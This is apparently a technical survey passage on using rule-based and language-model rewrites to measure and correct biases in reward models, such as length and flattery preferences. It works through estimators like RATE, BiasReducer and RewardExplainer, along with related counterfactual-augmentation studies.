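The simplest way to test whether a reward model rewards flattery is to compare the average scores of responses with and without it. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimator. It needs no rewriting, but it also attributes to flattery the effect of anything that tends to accompany it, such as length.

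What they want instead is the average treatment effect, a standard quantity in causal inference. For each response, imagine two versions that differ only in the feature:

effect for one response = score with the feature − score without it

The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over all responses. Averaging only over responses that already have the feature gives the effect on the treated, and averaging over the others gives the effect on the untreated. The last two can differ. For example, adding a compliment to a blunt answer might raise its score a lot, while removing one of five compliments from a gushing answer might barely change the score.

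Only one version of each response exists in the data, so a language model has to write the other. The single-rewrite estimator compares the original with its rewrite. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) has the model rewrite its rewrite to reverse the change, then compares the two rewrites.

### A case in which typo correction cancels

Suppose flattery adds 0.2 to a reward model's score and fixing typos adds 0.3. Suppose also that every original response contains typos and the rewriter always fixes them. The table shows how rewriting changes the scores of one response that originally contains flattery and one that does not.

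| Step | Starts with flattery | Starts without flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with typos | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| First rewrite | 1.6 (flattery removed) | 1.8 (flattery added) |
| Second rewrite | 1.8 (flattery restored) | 1.6 (flattery removed again) |
| Single-rewrite estimate | 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 | 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5 |
| Double-rewrite estimate | 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 | 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 |

The single rewrite makes flattery look harmful in one case and much more valuable than it is in the other. The double rewrite gives the right answer in both cases because it compares two texts that have both had their typos fixed.

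With equal numbers of each kind of response, the errors cancel and the single-rewrite estimates average to the correct 0.2. But if 80% of the responses start with flattery, the average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. The average is also wrong with equal numbers if only the flattering originals have typos. The other response then starts at 1.6, its estimate is 0.2, and the average is 0.05. So the single rewrite goes wrong when typos and flattery are correlated in the original data, and the same correlation biases the naive estimator.

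Real rewrites show a similar pattern. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, four long and four short, that GPT-4o made shorter or longer, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. Averaging these scores by hand gives a single-rewrite effect of length of 0.019 and a double-rewrite effect of 0.002. All eight single-rewrite differences favour the longer text, but only five of the double-rewrite differences do. Eight answers are too few to say much about ArmoRM, but the gap probably arises because GPT-4o changed more than length. For example, one short original reads "back then in the days of wolfenstein and quake", all in lower case, and GPT-4o tidied it while making it longer.

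### Two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the double-rewrite estimates are right on average and their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

The first is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. They may be random, but they must follow the same distribution whether the model is adding the feature or removing it. The second is that the off-target changes and the target feature contribute separately to the score:

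score = part that depends on the feature and the unchanged content + part that depends on the off-target changes

The proof uses the fact that, after rewriting, the second part has the same expected value with the feature as without it. Subtracting one score from the other therefore cancels the second part and leaves the effect of the feature.

A rewriter that shortens text only when removing flattery violates the first assumption. Suppose the shortening lowers the score by 0.1 points. For the response that starts without flattery, the first rewrite still scores 1.8, but the second removes the flattery, shortens the text and scores 1.5, so the estimate becomes 0.3. For the response that starts with flattery, the first rewrite shortens the text, and it may stay short in the second. If it does, both versions score 0.1 lower and the estimate is still 0.2. The average over the two responses is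 then 0.25, and adding more responses won't bring it closer to 0.2. This kind of rewriter is quite plausible, since deleting a compliment can easily lead to further cuts.

The first assumption also means treating a text the model has rewritten twice like one it has rewritten once. If the second rewrite adds another 0.05 of polish, the estimates in the table become 0.25 and 0.15. Their average is still right when treated and untreated responses are equally common, but the separate effect estimates for the two groups are wrong.

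The second assumption fails if the reward model responds to flattery differently in clean and messy text. For example, flattery might add 0.2 to the score of a well-written answer and nothing to the score of one full of typos. RATE compares two clean versions, so it would estimate the effect as 0.2 even though flattery has no effect on the messy originals. That estimate may still be useful if the reward model will mostly score clean text.

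Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate. They don't claim that the conditions hold exactly for GPT-4o.

### Experiments with a known answer

Testing the method required a feature whose true effect was fairly certain. The test used whether a film review starts with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore. Typos were added only to the reviews that start with a vowel, and the reward model FsfairX scored the texts.

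One such review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again ("It was great to see"), the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero as the share of misspelt words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

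The second experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which should respond to whether a review is positive and not to its length. The researchers built a series of datasets from about 9,000 film reviews, with positive reviews increasingly likely to be long. The series ran from a dataset in which half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one was short. Across the series, the naive estimate changed a great deal, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

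The correct estimate in both experiments is about zero, so a method that underestimated every effect would also do well. Failed rewrites could cause such underestimation, because a text that comes back unchanged contributes a difference of zero. For example, the first rewrite of a review that began "In the tilte" was supposed to start with a consonant, but it began "In the title".

A third experiment tested helpfulness, a feature that should have a real effect, using ArmoRM's scores for 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset. As the researchers made helpful responses more likely to also be complex, the naive estimate of helpfulness's effect rose, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with the double-rewrite estimate varying less. This shows that the double-rewrite estimate doesn't depend much on the mix of data. The experiment can't show that the estimate is the right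 size, because the true effect is unknown. A useful further test would be to plant an effect of known size, for example by adding 0.2 to the score of every response with the feature.

### Estimates for existing reward models

Reber and colleagues compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Failed rewrites would shrink all the estimates, so they can't explain why the double-rewrite method gave larger effects for sentiment.

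Double-rewrite estimates suggest that much of the apparent length bias in reward models comes from the naive method. One model, from the company NCSOFT, was built to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. By the double-rewrite estimate, its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

Reward models can still show length bias when test pairs are built by double rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs this way, and their four reward models chose the longer version much more often than people did.

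The method is cheap enough to use widely. Two rewrites for each of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

### Why a corrected pair can be a bad training example

The errors cancel only when averaged over many responses. Suppose the true effect of a feature is 0.2 and the double-rewrite differences vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.0. With 10,000 responses, the average will usually be within 0.02 of the truth. But if the differences follow a bell curve, about 42% of them will be negative, which is the wrong sign. The average can still be accurate despite these errors, but a reward model trained on the pairs learns from each one.

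In one of the printed samples, the user asks for hit songs from the early 2000s and the original response lists five. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s" and left out the list. Asked to make that more helpful, it wrote "Of course! Here are some songs from the 2000s that you might enjoy exploring:" but didn't add any songs. The three responses scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, in that order. The second rewrite is supposed to be the helpful one, but a developer who labelled it as chosen would be training the reward model to prefer a cheerful opening.

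Some rewrites keep almost nothing of the original. A response about treatments for anxiety became "There are pills and talking", and then a reply asking the user for more details. In three of the eight printed samples for helpfulness, the version meant to be helpful scored below the version meant to be unhelpful. GPT-4o tended to answer questions instead of rewriting them until the researchers told it not to. When a text had no sentiment to change, the result could be absurd, such as a question about folding clothes so that they are "annoyingly the same size".

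Each training pair therefore needs its own validity check, whether or not the developer rewrites twice. One advantage of pairing two rewrites, instead of an original and its rewrite, is that both have the rewriter's style, so the reward model can't learn to tell them apart by it.

### Subtracting a control rewrite

Off-target changes can also be measured separately. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, studied how often a language model changes its answer to a medical question when the patient's gender changes. Across 919 cases, swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like gender bias.

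They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than the paraphrase's. The comparison can still detect real bias. It showed a clear gender effect when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

This baseline would matter for DynaCF if a language model wrote its probes. DynaCF uses only the size of a margin change, so a rise from fixing typos and a fall from losing a detail would not cancel out, even when averaged over many probes.

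*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a control more directly. It finds the directions in a reward model's internal representation that correspond to features such as length and confidence, then adjusts the final scoring layer to depend on them less. For verbosity, and for emojis and exclamation marks, it subtracts the change caused by a matched control rewrite from the change caused by the targeted rewrite. In the flattery example, a control that kept the flattery and fixed the typos would score 1.8, and the version without flattery scores 1.6, so the difference is the correct 0.2.

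BiasReducer also reserves one internal "artifact" direction for changes that many different rewrites share, to avoid counting the rewriter's habits as length or confidence. It leaves that direction out of the adjustments.

Across five reward models, the version of BiasReducer that combines several adjustments raised average accuracy on RM-Bench Hard from 52.5% to 60.8%. Fine-tuning the same models on the rewritten pairs, mixed with ordinary data, raised it to only 54.5%. This fits the idea that imperfect rewrites are more useful for measuring a bias than as training examples, but other differences between the methods could also explain the gap. BiasReducer selected its adjustments with access to the benchmark's responses, though not the labels, and the two methods differ in many ways besides how they treat off-target changes.

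### Making smaller edits with RewardExplainer

RewardExplainer, a method by He and colleagues, is designed to prevent off-target changes rather than cancel them. It trains a language model to describe why a reward model scored one response above another, for example "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". A description passes the test if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring response lowers its score.

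The rewriting works in three steps:

1. A language model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other. If not, the program discards the description.
2. The model copies out up to five short phrases, of at most five words each, that show the behaviour.
3. A rewriter edits the text around those phrases, with instructions to leave everything else as it was, including any mistakes.

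The table gives all the judges' scores for edits to 50 response pairs, including some given earlier. It compares this evidence-guided rewriting with a direct instruction to add or remove the behaviour, and with a random edit made without knowing the behaviour.

| Method | Add, GPT-5-mini | Remove, GPT-5-mini | Add, GPT-4.1-mini | Remove, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-guided | 9.60 | 9.32 | 9.49 | 9.19 |
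| Direct instruction | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Random edit | 3.17 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 4.21 |

Guidance helped mainly with removals, where the gain was 1.35 points according to GPT-5-mini and 0.76 according to GPT-4.1-mini. A behaviour such as a friendly tone can be spread over a whole response, so it makes sense that a list of phrases helps the rewriter find it.

Part of the gain may come from the first step, which discards unclear behaviours before rewriting. Direct rewriting did not include this screening, and He and colleagues attribute their result to the combined effect of screening and guidance. Applying both methods only to the behaviours that passed the screen would be a fairer test of the phrases alone.

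### Limits of the judges' scores

GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the rewrites, gave scores that showed a larger advantage for guided removals than GPT-4.1-mini's did. It is reassuring that both models' scores favoured guided removals, but the models come from the same company and could miss the same mistakes. Each score also reflects both whether the behaviour changed and whether everything else stayed the same, so an 8 could mean a partial removal or a complete one with side effects.

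The printed examples include unintended changes that a judge could easily miss. In one, the rewriter was supposed to add the source of the information to the answer "FM system". It wrote "According to the statement, FM systems", which also corrects the singular to a plural. The score rose from −1.82 to −0.62, and some of that rise may come from the correction. In another, the rewriter was supposed to make a confused answer to "Why can cattle fly?" more direct. It added the opening "No—cattle cannot fly", and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But this also added a clear and correct statement to an answer that had implied cattle have wings.

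More generally, the judges rate how much of the text changed, but the measurement depends on how much the change affects the reward model's score. Correcting a plural, for example, is a tiny edit that could raise the score a lot. Reber and colleagues' procedure checks for this more directly by reversing the edit and testing whether the scores return to their original values. When they did this for sentiment in a set of chatbot conversations, the scores did not return, which revealed off-target changes that might have looked minor in the text.

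Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour gives RewardExplainer some protection against unintended changes. If rewriting tends to raise scores, almost any added behaviour will seem to be rewarded, but removing it will often fail to lower the score, and the explanation will be rejected. The same rule can also reject true explanations. In the flattery example, removing the flattery raised the score from 1.5 to 1.6 because the rewrite also removed the typos, so the description "flatters the user" would fail even though the reward model does reward flattery.

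He and colleagues also fine-tuned three reward models to correct biases that RewardExplainer had found. They used an equal mix of ordinary pairs and the filtered pairs described earlier, in which the rejected response gains a surface cue. For RM-Mistral-7B, six biases with 500 pairs each would give 3,000 rewrites, and 775 remained after filtering. The model's accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models are misled by superficial tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Fine-tuning on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary, raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain didn't require the rewrites. For the other two models, the figure was about 60%.

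## Rules and rewriting compared

Liu and colleagues chose rules over free-form rewriting for DynaCF but didn't test rewriting. A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that trains the same reward model on both kinds of counterfactual. Comparing the published results of DynaCF and Crome doesn't show which kind works better, because the two methods also differ in their training data, base models and use of the counterfactuals. The closest direct comparisons are two 2022 studies of text classification, which tested freer generation against more restricted edits.

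### Freer generation in text classification

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, reversed the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and allowed much larger changes than swapping a word. Their method has three steps:

1. A program picks out the concepts in the original sentence, mostly nouns such as "movie" and "plot devices".
2. Two copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learn to write only positive or only negative text.
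3. The copy with the opposite sentiment writes a new sentence, and a search procedure pushes it to include the concepts.

One version of the method starts from the first word of the original. The other keeps the longest neutral opening, so its output stays closer to the original.

One comparison tested a freer rewriting method against two automatic word-level methods. One of the word-level methods replaces sentiment words with antonyms, and the other deletes or replaces them. Given "The scenery looks like cheap Theatre", the antonym method wrote "expensive theatre". The other word-level method deleted "cheap", which left the sentiment unclear. The freer method wrote "The scenery, the music, and the theatre are all top notch."

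The table gives the accuracy (%) of classifiers trained on 8,173 original sentences plus 2,203 counterfactuals from each source, averaged over 30 runs.

| Counterfactuals added | Film reviews edited by experts | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 90.4 | 77.9 | 94.7 |
| Words deleted or replaced | 86.7 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 93.2 |
| Antonyms | 89.4 | 91.0 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Freer generation, neutral opening kept | 90.0 | 91.9 | 78.7 | 94.8 |
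| Written by people | 92.8 | 91.9 | 80.3 | 94.5 |

Freer generation beat both word-level methods on every test, but its lead over antonyms was never much more than a point. The GPT-2 copies had also been trained on a separate labelled set of film-review sentences, so some of the lead may come from the extra data. Howard and colleagues generated several versions of each sentence. On three of these four tests, training on the versions closest to the original gave better results than training on the most distant ones.

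In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to stop a language model from making the same few edits repeatedly. Their search model looks through about 8 million review sentences for ones that resemble the original but have the opposite sentiment. A program extracts keywords from these sentences, and GPT-3 uses the keywords to edit the original. When a review called a film "low class torture", GPT-3 alone changed this to "high class torture", while GPT-3 with the keywords wrote "high class production".

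They also tested the method on the inference task described earlier, using about 9,500 edits. One of the comparisons was Tailor, a program that they limited to a single kind of structural edit. On HANS, a test that penalises classifiers for relying on words shared by the premise and the hypothesis, the results were:

| Edits added | Accuracy on HANS (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2 |
| GPT-3 alone | 64.4 |
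| Tailor | 70.7 |
| GPT-3 with retrieved keywords | 72.6 |

The free-form edits were worse than no edits, and worse than edits from a program that made only one kind. This is probably because GPT-3 made the easiest changes too often without the keywords. About 15% of its edits changed a negation and 23% swapped a few words, compared with 7% and 12% with the keywords. So using a language model doesn't guarantee varied counterfactuals.

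Both studies produced many failed edits. Howard and colleagues checked 50 examples from each method and found that the sentiment had changed as intended in 24% and 28% of examples from the two word-level methods, and in 40% and 46% from the two freer methods. Dixit and colleagues found wrong labels on about 40% of their edits. The classifiers still improved, perhaps because most of the training data was original. Current language models should fail much less often, so these studies are better evidence about the trade-offs than about today's error rates.

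### Five points of comparison

| Point | Rules | Free-form rewriting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of cues | Cues with a recognisable marker | Also vagueness, jargon and sycophancy | Mostly argument |
| Accuracy of the edit | High for clear patterns | Depends on the cue and the rewriter | Separate measurements, no shared test |
| Coverage | Unreported for DynaCF | Higher in one sentiment study | Measurement outside reward modelling |
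| Cost | Almost nothing per edit | Tens to hundreds of dollars per dataset | Published prices and arithmetic |
| Style brought in | No new style, but sometimes awkward text | The rewriter's own habits | Measured for rewriting, mostly argument for rules |

The clearest advantage of rewriting is that it can handle cues, such as vagueness, that rules miss. Some evidence also supports letting a language model look for cues that no developer listed. He and colleagues compared open-ended explanations of a reward model's choices with explanations based on a fixed list of attributes. For the reward model FsfairX, 36% of GPT-4o's open-ended explanations passed their test of adding and removing the behaviour, compared with 21% of those based on the fixed list. Their own explainer reached 48% after training on the reward model's reactions. But this test measures whether a description is right, which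 is only the first step towards a good edit.

The available accuracy figures come from different tasks. The hand-written Spanish rules described earlier were right 97% of the time but made only about half of the necessary changes. The guided rewrites by He and colleagues scored above 9 out of 10 with a language-model judge, but nobody has scored DynaCF's rules with the same judge. Rules should do better than rewriting on Markdown marks. Howard and colleagues' freer method was right more often than word swaps for sentiment, which is spread over a sentence.

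Their study also gives the only direct figures on coverage. From the same 8,173 sentences, the word-level methods produced 2,203 and 2,571 counterfactuals, and the freer methods produced 4,732 and 7,264. But the version that kept a neutral opening had no text to start from when the sentiment came first, as in "Long, boring, blasphemous." A filter can also remove most of what a rewriter produces, as RewardExplainer's did.

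Cost was once a good reason to prefer rules. Howard and colleagues needed 40 processor-hours (32 graphics processors for 75 minutes) to generate their sentences, while training a classifier took about 12 minutes on one processor. Rewriting by language models is now cheap. Three rewrites for each of DynaCF's 40,476 training samples would cost about $24 at the rate Srivastava and colleagues paid for Crome, and about $150 at the rate for the double rewrites of film reviews. Longer responses and validity checks by a judge would add to this, but the hours needed to write good rules might cost a developer more. Scoring the counterfactuals during training costs about the same whether rules or a language model produced them.

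Rewriting is clearly worse at preserving style, as GPT-4o showed when it corrected typos without being asked. However, mechanical edits can also introduce unintended changes. Howard and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text less predictable. The antonym edits averaged 65.6, human edits 19.3 and the freer versions 12.7 to 14.1. Some of the gap arises because the antonym program strips apostrophes and other punctuation. Still, a reward model that gives such a text a lower score may be reacting to its awkwardness rather than to the missing cue.

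### When edits change only some of the content

A narrow range of edits can also lead a classifier to ignore useful features, as Joshi and He (2021) explain with a small linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise is that two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes the hypothesis false. If editors only change the verb, a classifier can learn to check verbs and ignore numbers.

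In the model, the label is +1 or −1. Each feature averages +μ for one label and −μ for the other, with a variance of 1, so a larger μ makes the feature more informative. Robust features keep this relationship to the label everywhere, while the spurious one may lose it at test time. A counterfactual reverses the label and moves the edited features to their averages for the new label. The unedited features stay the same, so they no longer predict the label across the two versions.

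Fitting the model by least squares gives each feature that still predicts the label a weight of

weight = μ / (1 + sum of μ² over all features that still predict the label)

The other features get a weight of zero. The example has two robust features, with μ² of 0.2 and 0.8, and a spurious one with μ² of 1. The error in the table is the average squared difference from the ideal classifier's predictions, which use only the robust features. Both the error and the accuracy are for test data in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

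| Training data | Weight, robust 1 | Weight, robust 2 | Weight, spurious | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 76% |
| Both robust features edited | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Only robust feature 1 edited | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 67% |

Editing both robust features recovers the ideal classifier. Editing only the weaker one removes the weight on the spurious feature, but it also removes the weight on the stronger robust feature, and the resulting classifier is worse than one trained without augmentation.

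Joshi and He state that when the squared means of the robust features add up to 1, partial editing does harm if the edited part is below about 0.77. Their proof leaves out the correlation between the two robust features, and including it lowers the threshold to 0.5. Their formula would give an error of 0.47 instead of 0.33 in the last row. The harm also depends on the spurious feature at test time. If it pointed the wrong way, the accuracy of the classifier trained on originals would fall to 50%, while that of the classifier trained on partly edited data would stay at 67%.

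Joshi and He sorted the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected for the inference task into six types. They trained classifiers, each on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and compared them with a classifier trained on 1,400 originals. The table gives accuracy (%) on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase change | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
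|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| With word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| With insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| With phrase changes | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word swaps or insertions improved results on edits of the same type and worsened them on most other types, as the model predicts. Phrase changes, which are a broad category, did little harm. Accuracy on a different inference dataset rose as the number of edit types increased, even though the amount of training data stayed the same.

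The harm was smaller when edits made up less of the data. When a tenth of the 7,000 training examples were edits, the augmented classifiers no longer did consistently worse than the baseline. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, 683 word-swap edits among 9,427 examples improved accuracy on all five edit types tested.

The human edits also strengthened a shortcut. Contradictions already contained "not" more often than other examples, and the edits widened the gap. On a test where negation words are misleading, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

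### What follows for edits that only remove a cue

The damage in the linear model comes from reversing the label while the other robust features stay the same. Edits that only remove a cue don't reverse the label, whether a developer uses them as probes, with tie labels or with a penalty. An edit that misses some of the cues therefore has a different effect from one that misses some of the content.

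The same formula shows this for a case with one content feature and two cues, headings and flattery, each with μ² of 1. Training on the originals gives all three a weight of 0.25. If cue counterfactuals reduce the weight on headings to zero, the other two weights rise to 0.33. When neither cue is related to quality, accuracy rises from 72% to 76%, so removing one cue helps even though the other remains. But the absolute weight on flattery has risen by a third, so a developer who corrects for headings should measure flattery again.

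Content counterfactuals for reward models, such as Crome's, are closer to what Joshi and He studied, but preference pairs reduce the problem. If an original and its degraded copy differ only in accuracy, everything they share cancels out of the margin in a linear reward model, so training on the pair doesn't directly teach the model to ignore completeness or clarity. It can still do so indirectly, because a large weight on accuracy also widens the margins of ordinary pairs and leaves less to learn from them. More than two-thirds of the pairs in Crome's final dataset are new, so it probably matters that its rewriter lists five qualities for each prompt. A rule that only replaced final answers would give much narrower training.

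### Correcting a noisy edit by repeating it

Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, observe that both hand-written rules and algorithmic edits can leave unwanted information in the training data. They train a selector, a network that picks the sentences that best predict the label. They then edit those sentences to reverse the label, add the results to the originals, train a new selector on the combined data, and repeat.

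Suppose the label should depend on how a beer smells, and the review reads "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." A poor selector might pick the second sentence, and the edited review would say that the beer tastes terrible and have a negative label, which would teach the next model that taste decides the label. If the program instead replaces the second sentence with "It smells terrible", the review contradicts itself but is less harmful, because the new text is about smell.

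In a simplified setting, Plyler and Chi prove that repetition lowers the selector's error rate if that rate starts below a threshold. If it starts above the threshold, each round makes the edits worse until the selector settles on the wrong feature. They report better results than the baselines in all eight experiments, two of which used datasets generated by a language model.

A reward model could choose its own edits in a similar way, but the threshold is a serious concern. A model that scores below chance on RM-Bench Hard often rewards style over content when the two conflict. If it chose which parts of a response to treat as content, repeating the process could strengthen this bias. Fixed rules and written instructions avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the reward model currently rewards.

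### Mixed designs

Rules and language models can share the work in several ways:

- **By sample:** rules edit whatever they can, and a language model handles the samples without a valid counterfactual.
- **By cue:** rules always edit formatting and spacing, and a language model always edits vagueness and jargon.
- **Within one edit:** a language model marks the phrases to delete, and a program deletes them.

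Dividing the work between rules and rewriting by sample would increase coverage the most, but margin changes from the two methods may not be comparable. Dividing it by cue would avoid some of this problem, since the same program would make every headings probe. Having a program make the deletions would keep out the rewriter's phrasing and would work as easily on filler in Chinese as in English, but it could not make a vague answer specific.

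None of these designs appears in the DynaCF, Crome or RewardExplainer experiments, and it isn't clear whether anyone has tried them on a reward model. RewardExplainer comes closest to the third, but its language model still writes the edited text. The best evidence for combining methods comes from CORE, which uses a search model, a fixed keyword rule and GPT-3. On tweets it reached 78.1%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-3 alone and 74.1% for the retrieved text alone. But when a simpler search method based on word counts replaced the search model, accuracy on HANS fell to 60.5%, below the 68.2% without any edits.

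### The missing experiment

A fair test would start with one dataset, such as the one DynaCF used, and make two edits of each chosen response for the same cue, one by rule and one by a language model. It would need the following controls:

- **Matched coverage:** only samples with a valid edit from both methods get a counterfactual, and every other sample gets the same treatment in both versions.
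- **Checked validity:** people who don't know the source of an edit judge whether the cue is gone and whether the content is intact, for a few hundred edits from each method.
- **The same training use:** one comparison uses the edits as probes and another uses them with tie labels, since a bad edit does more harm with a tie label.
- **Equal average weights:** in the probe comparison, the weights have the same average in both versions, so that larger margin changes from rewrites don't simply act as a smaller step size.

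The experiment would also need many training runs. If results on RM-Bench Hard varied as much as they did for the patterning method, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With five runs each, the experiment could detect a difference of four or five points, but detecting a difference of two would take at least 20 runs each.

Matching coverage isolates the quality of the edits, but it also removes the main advantage of rewriting, its ability to edit samples and cues that rules can't. A second comparison should therefore let each method edit everything it can. If rewriting did better only in the second comparison, its benefit would come from wider coverage, and it would make sense to keep rules for the cues they already handle and use a language model for the rest. If rewriting did much worse in the first, the human checks would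 help show whether lost content was the cause or the rewriter's style was a more likely explanation.
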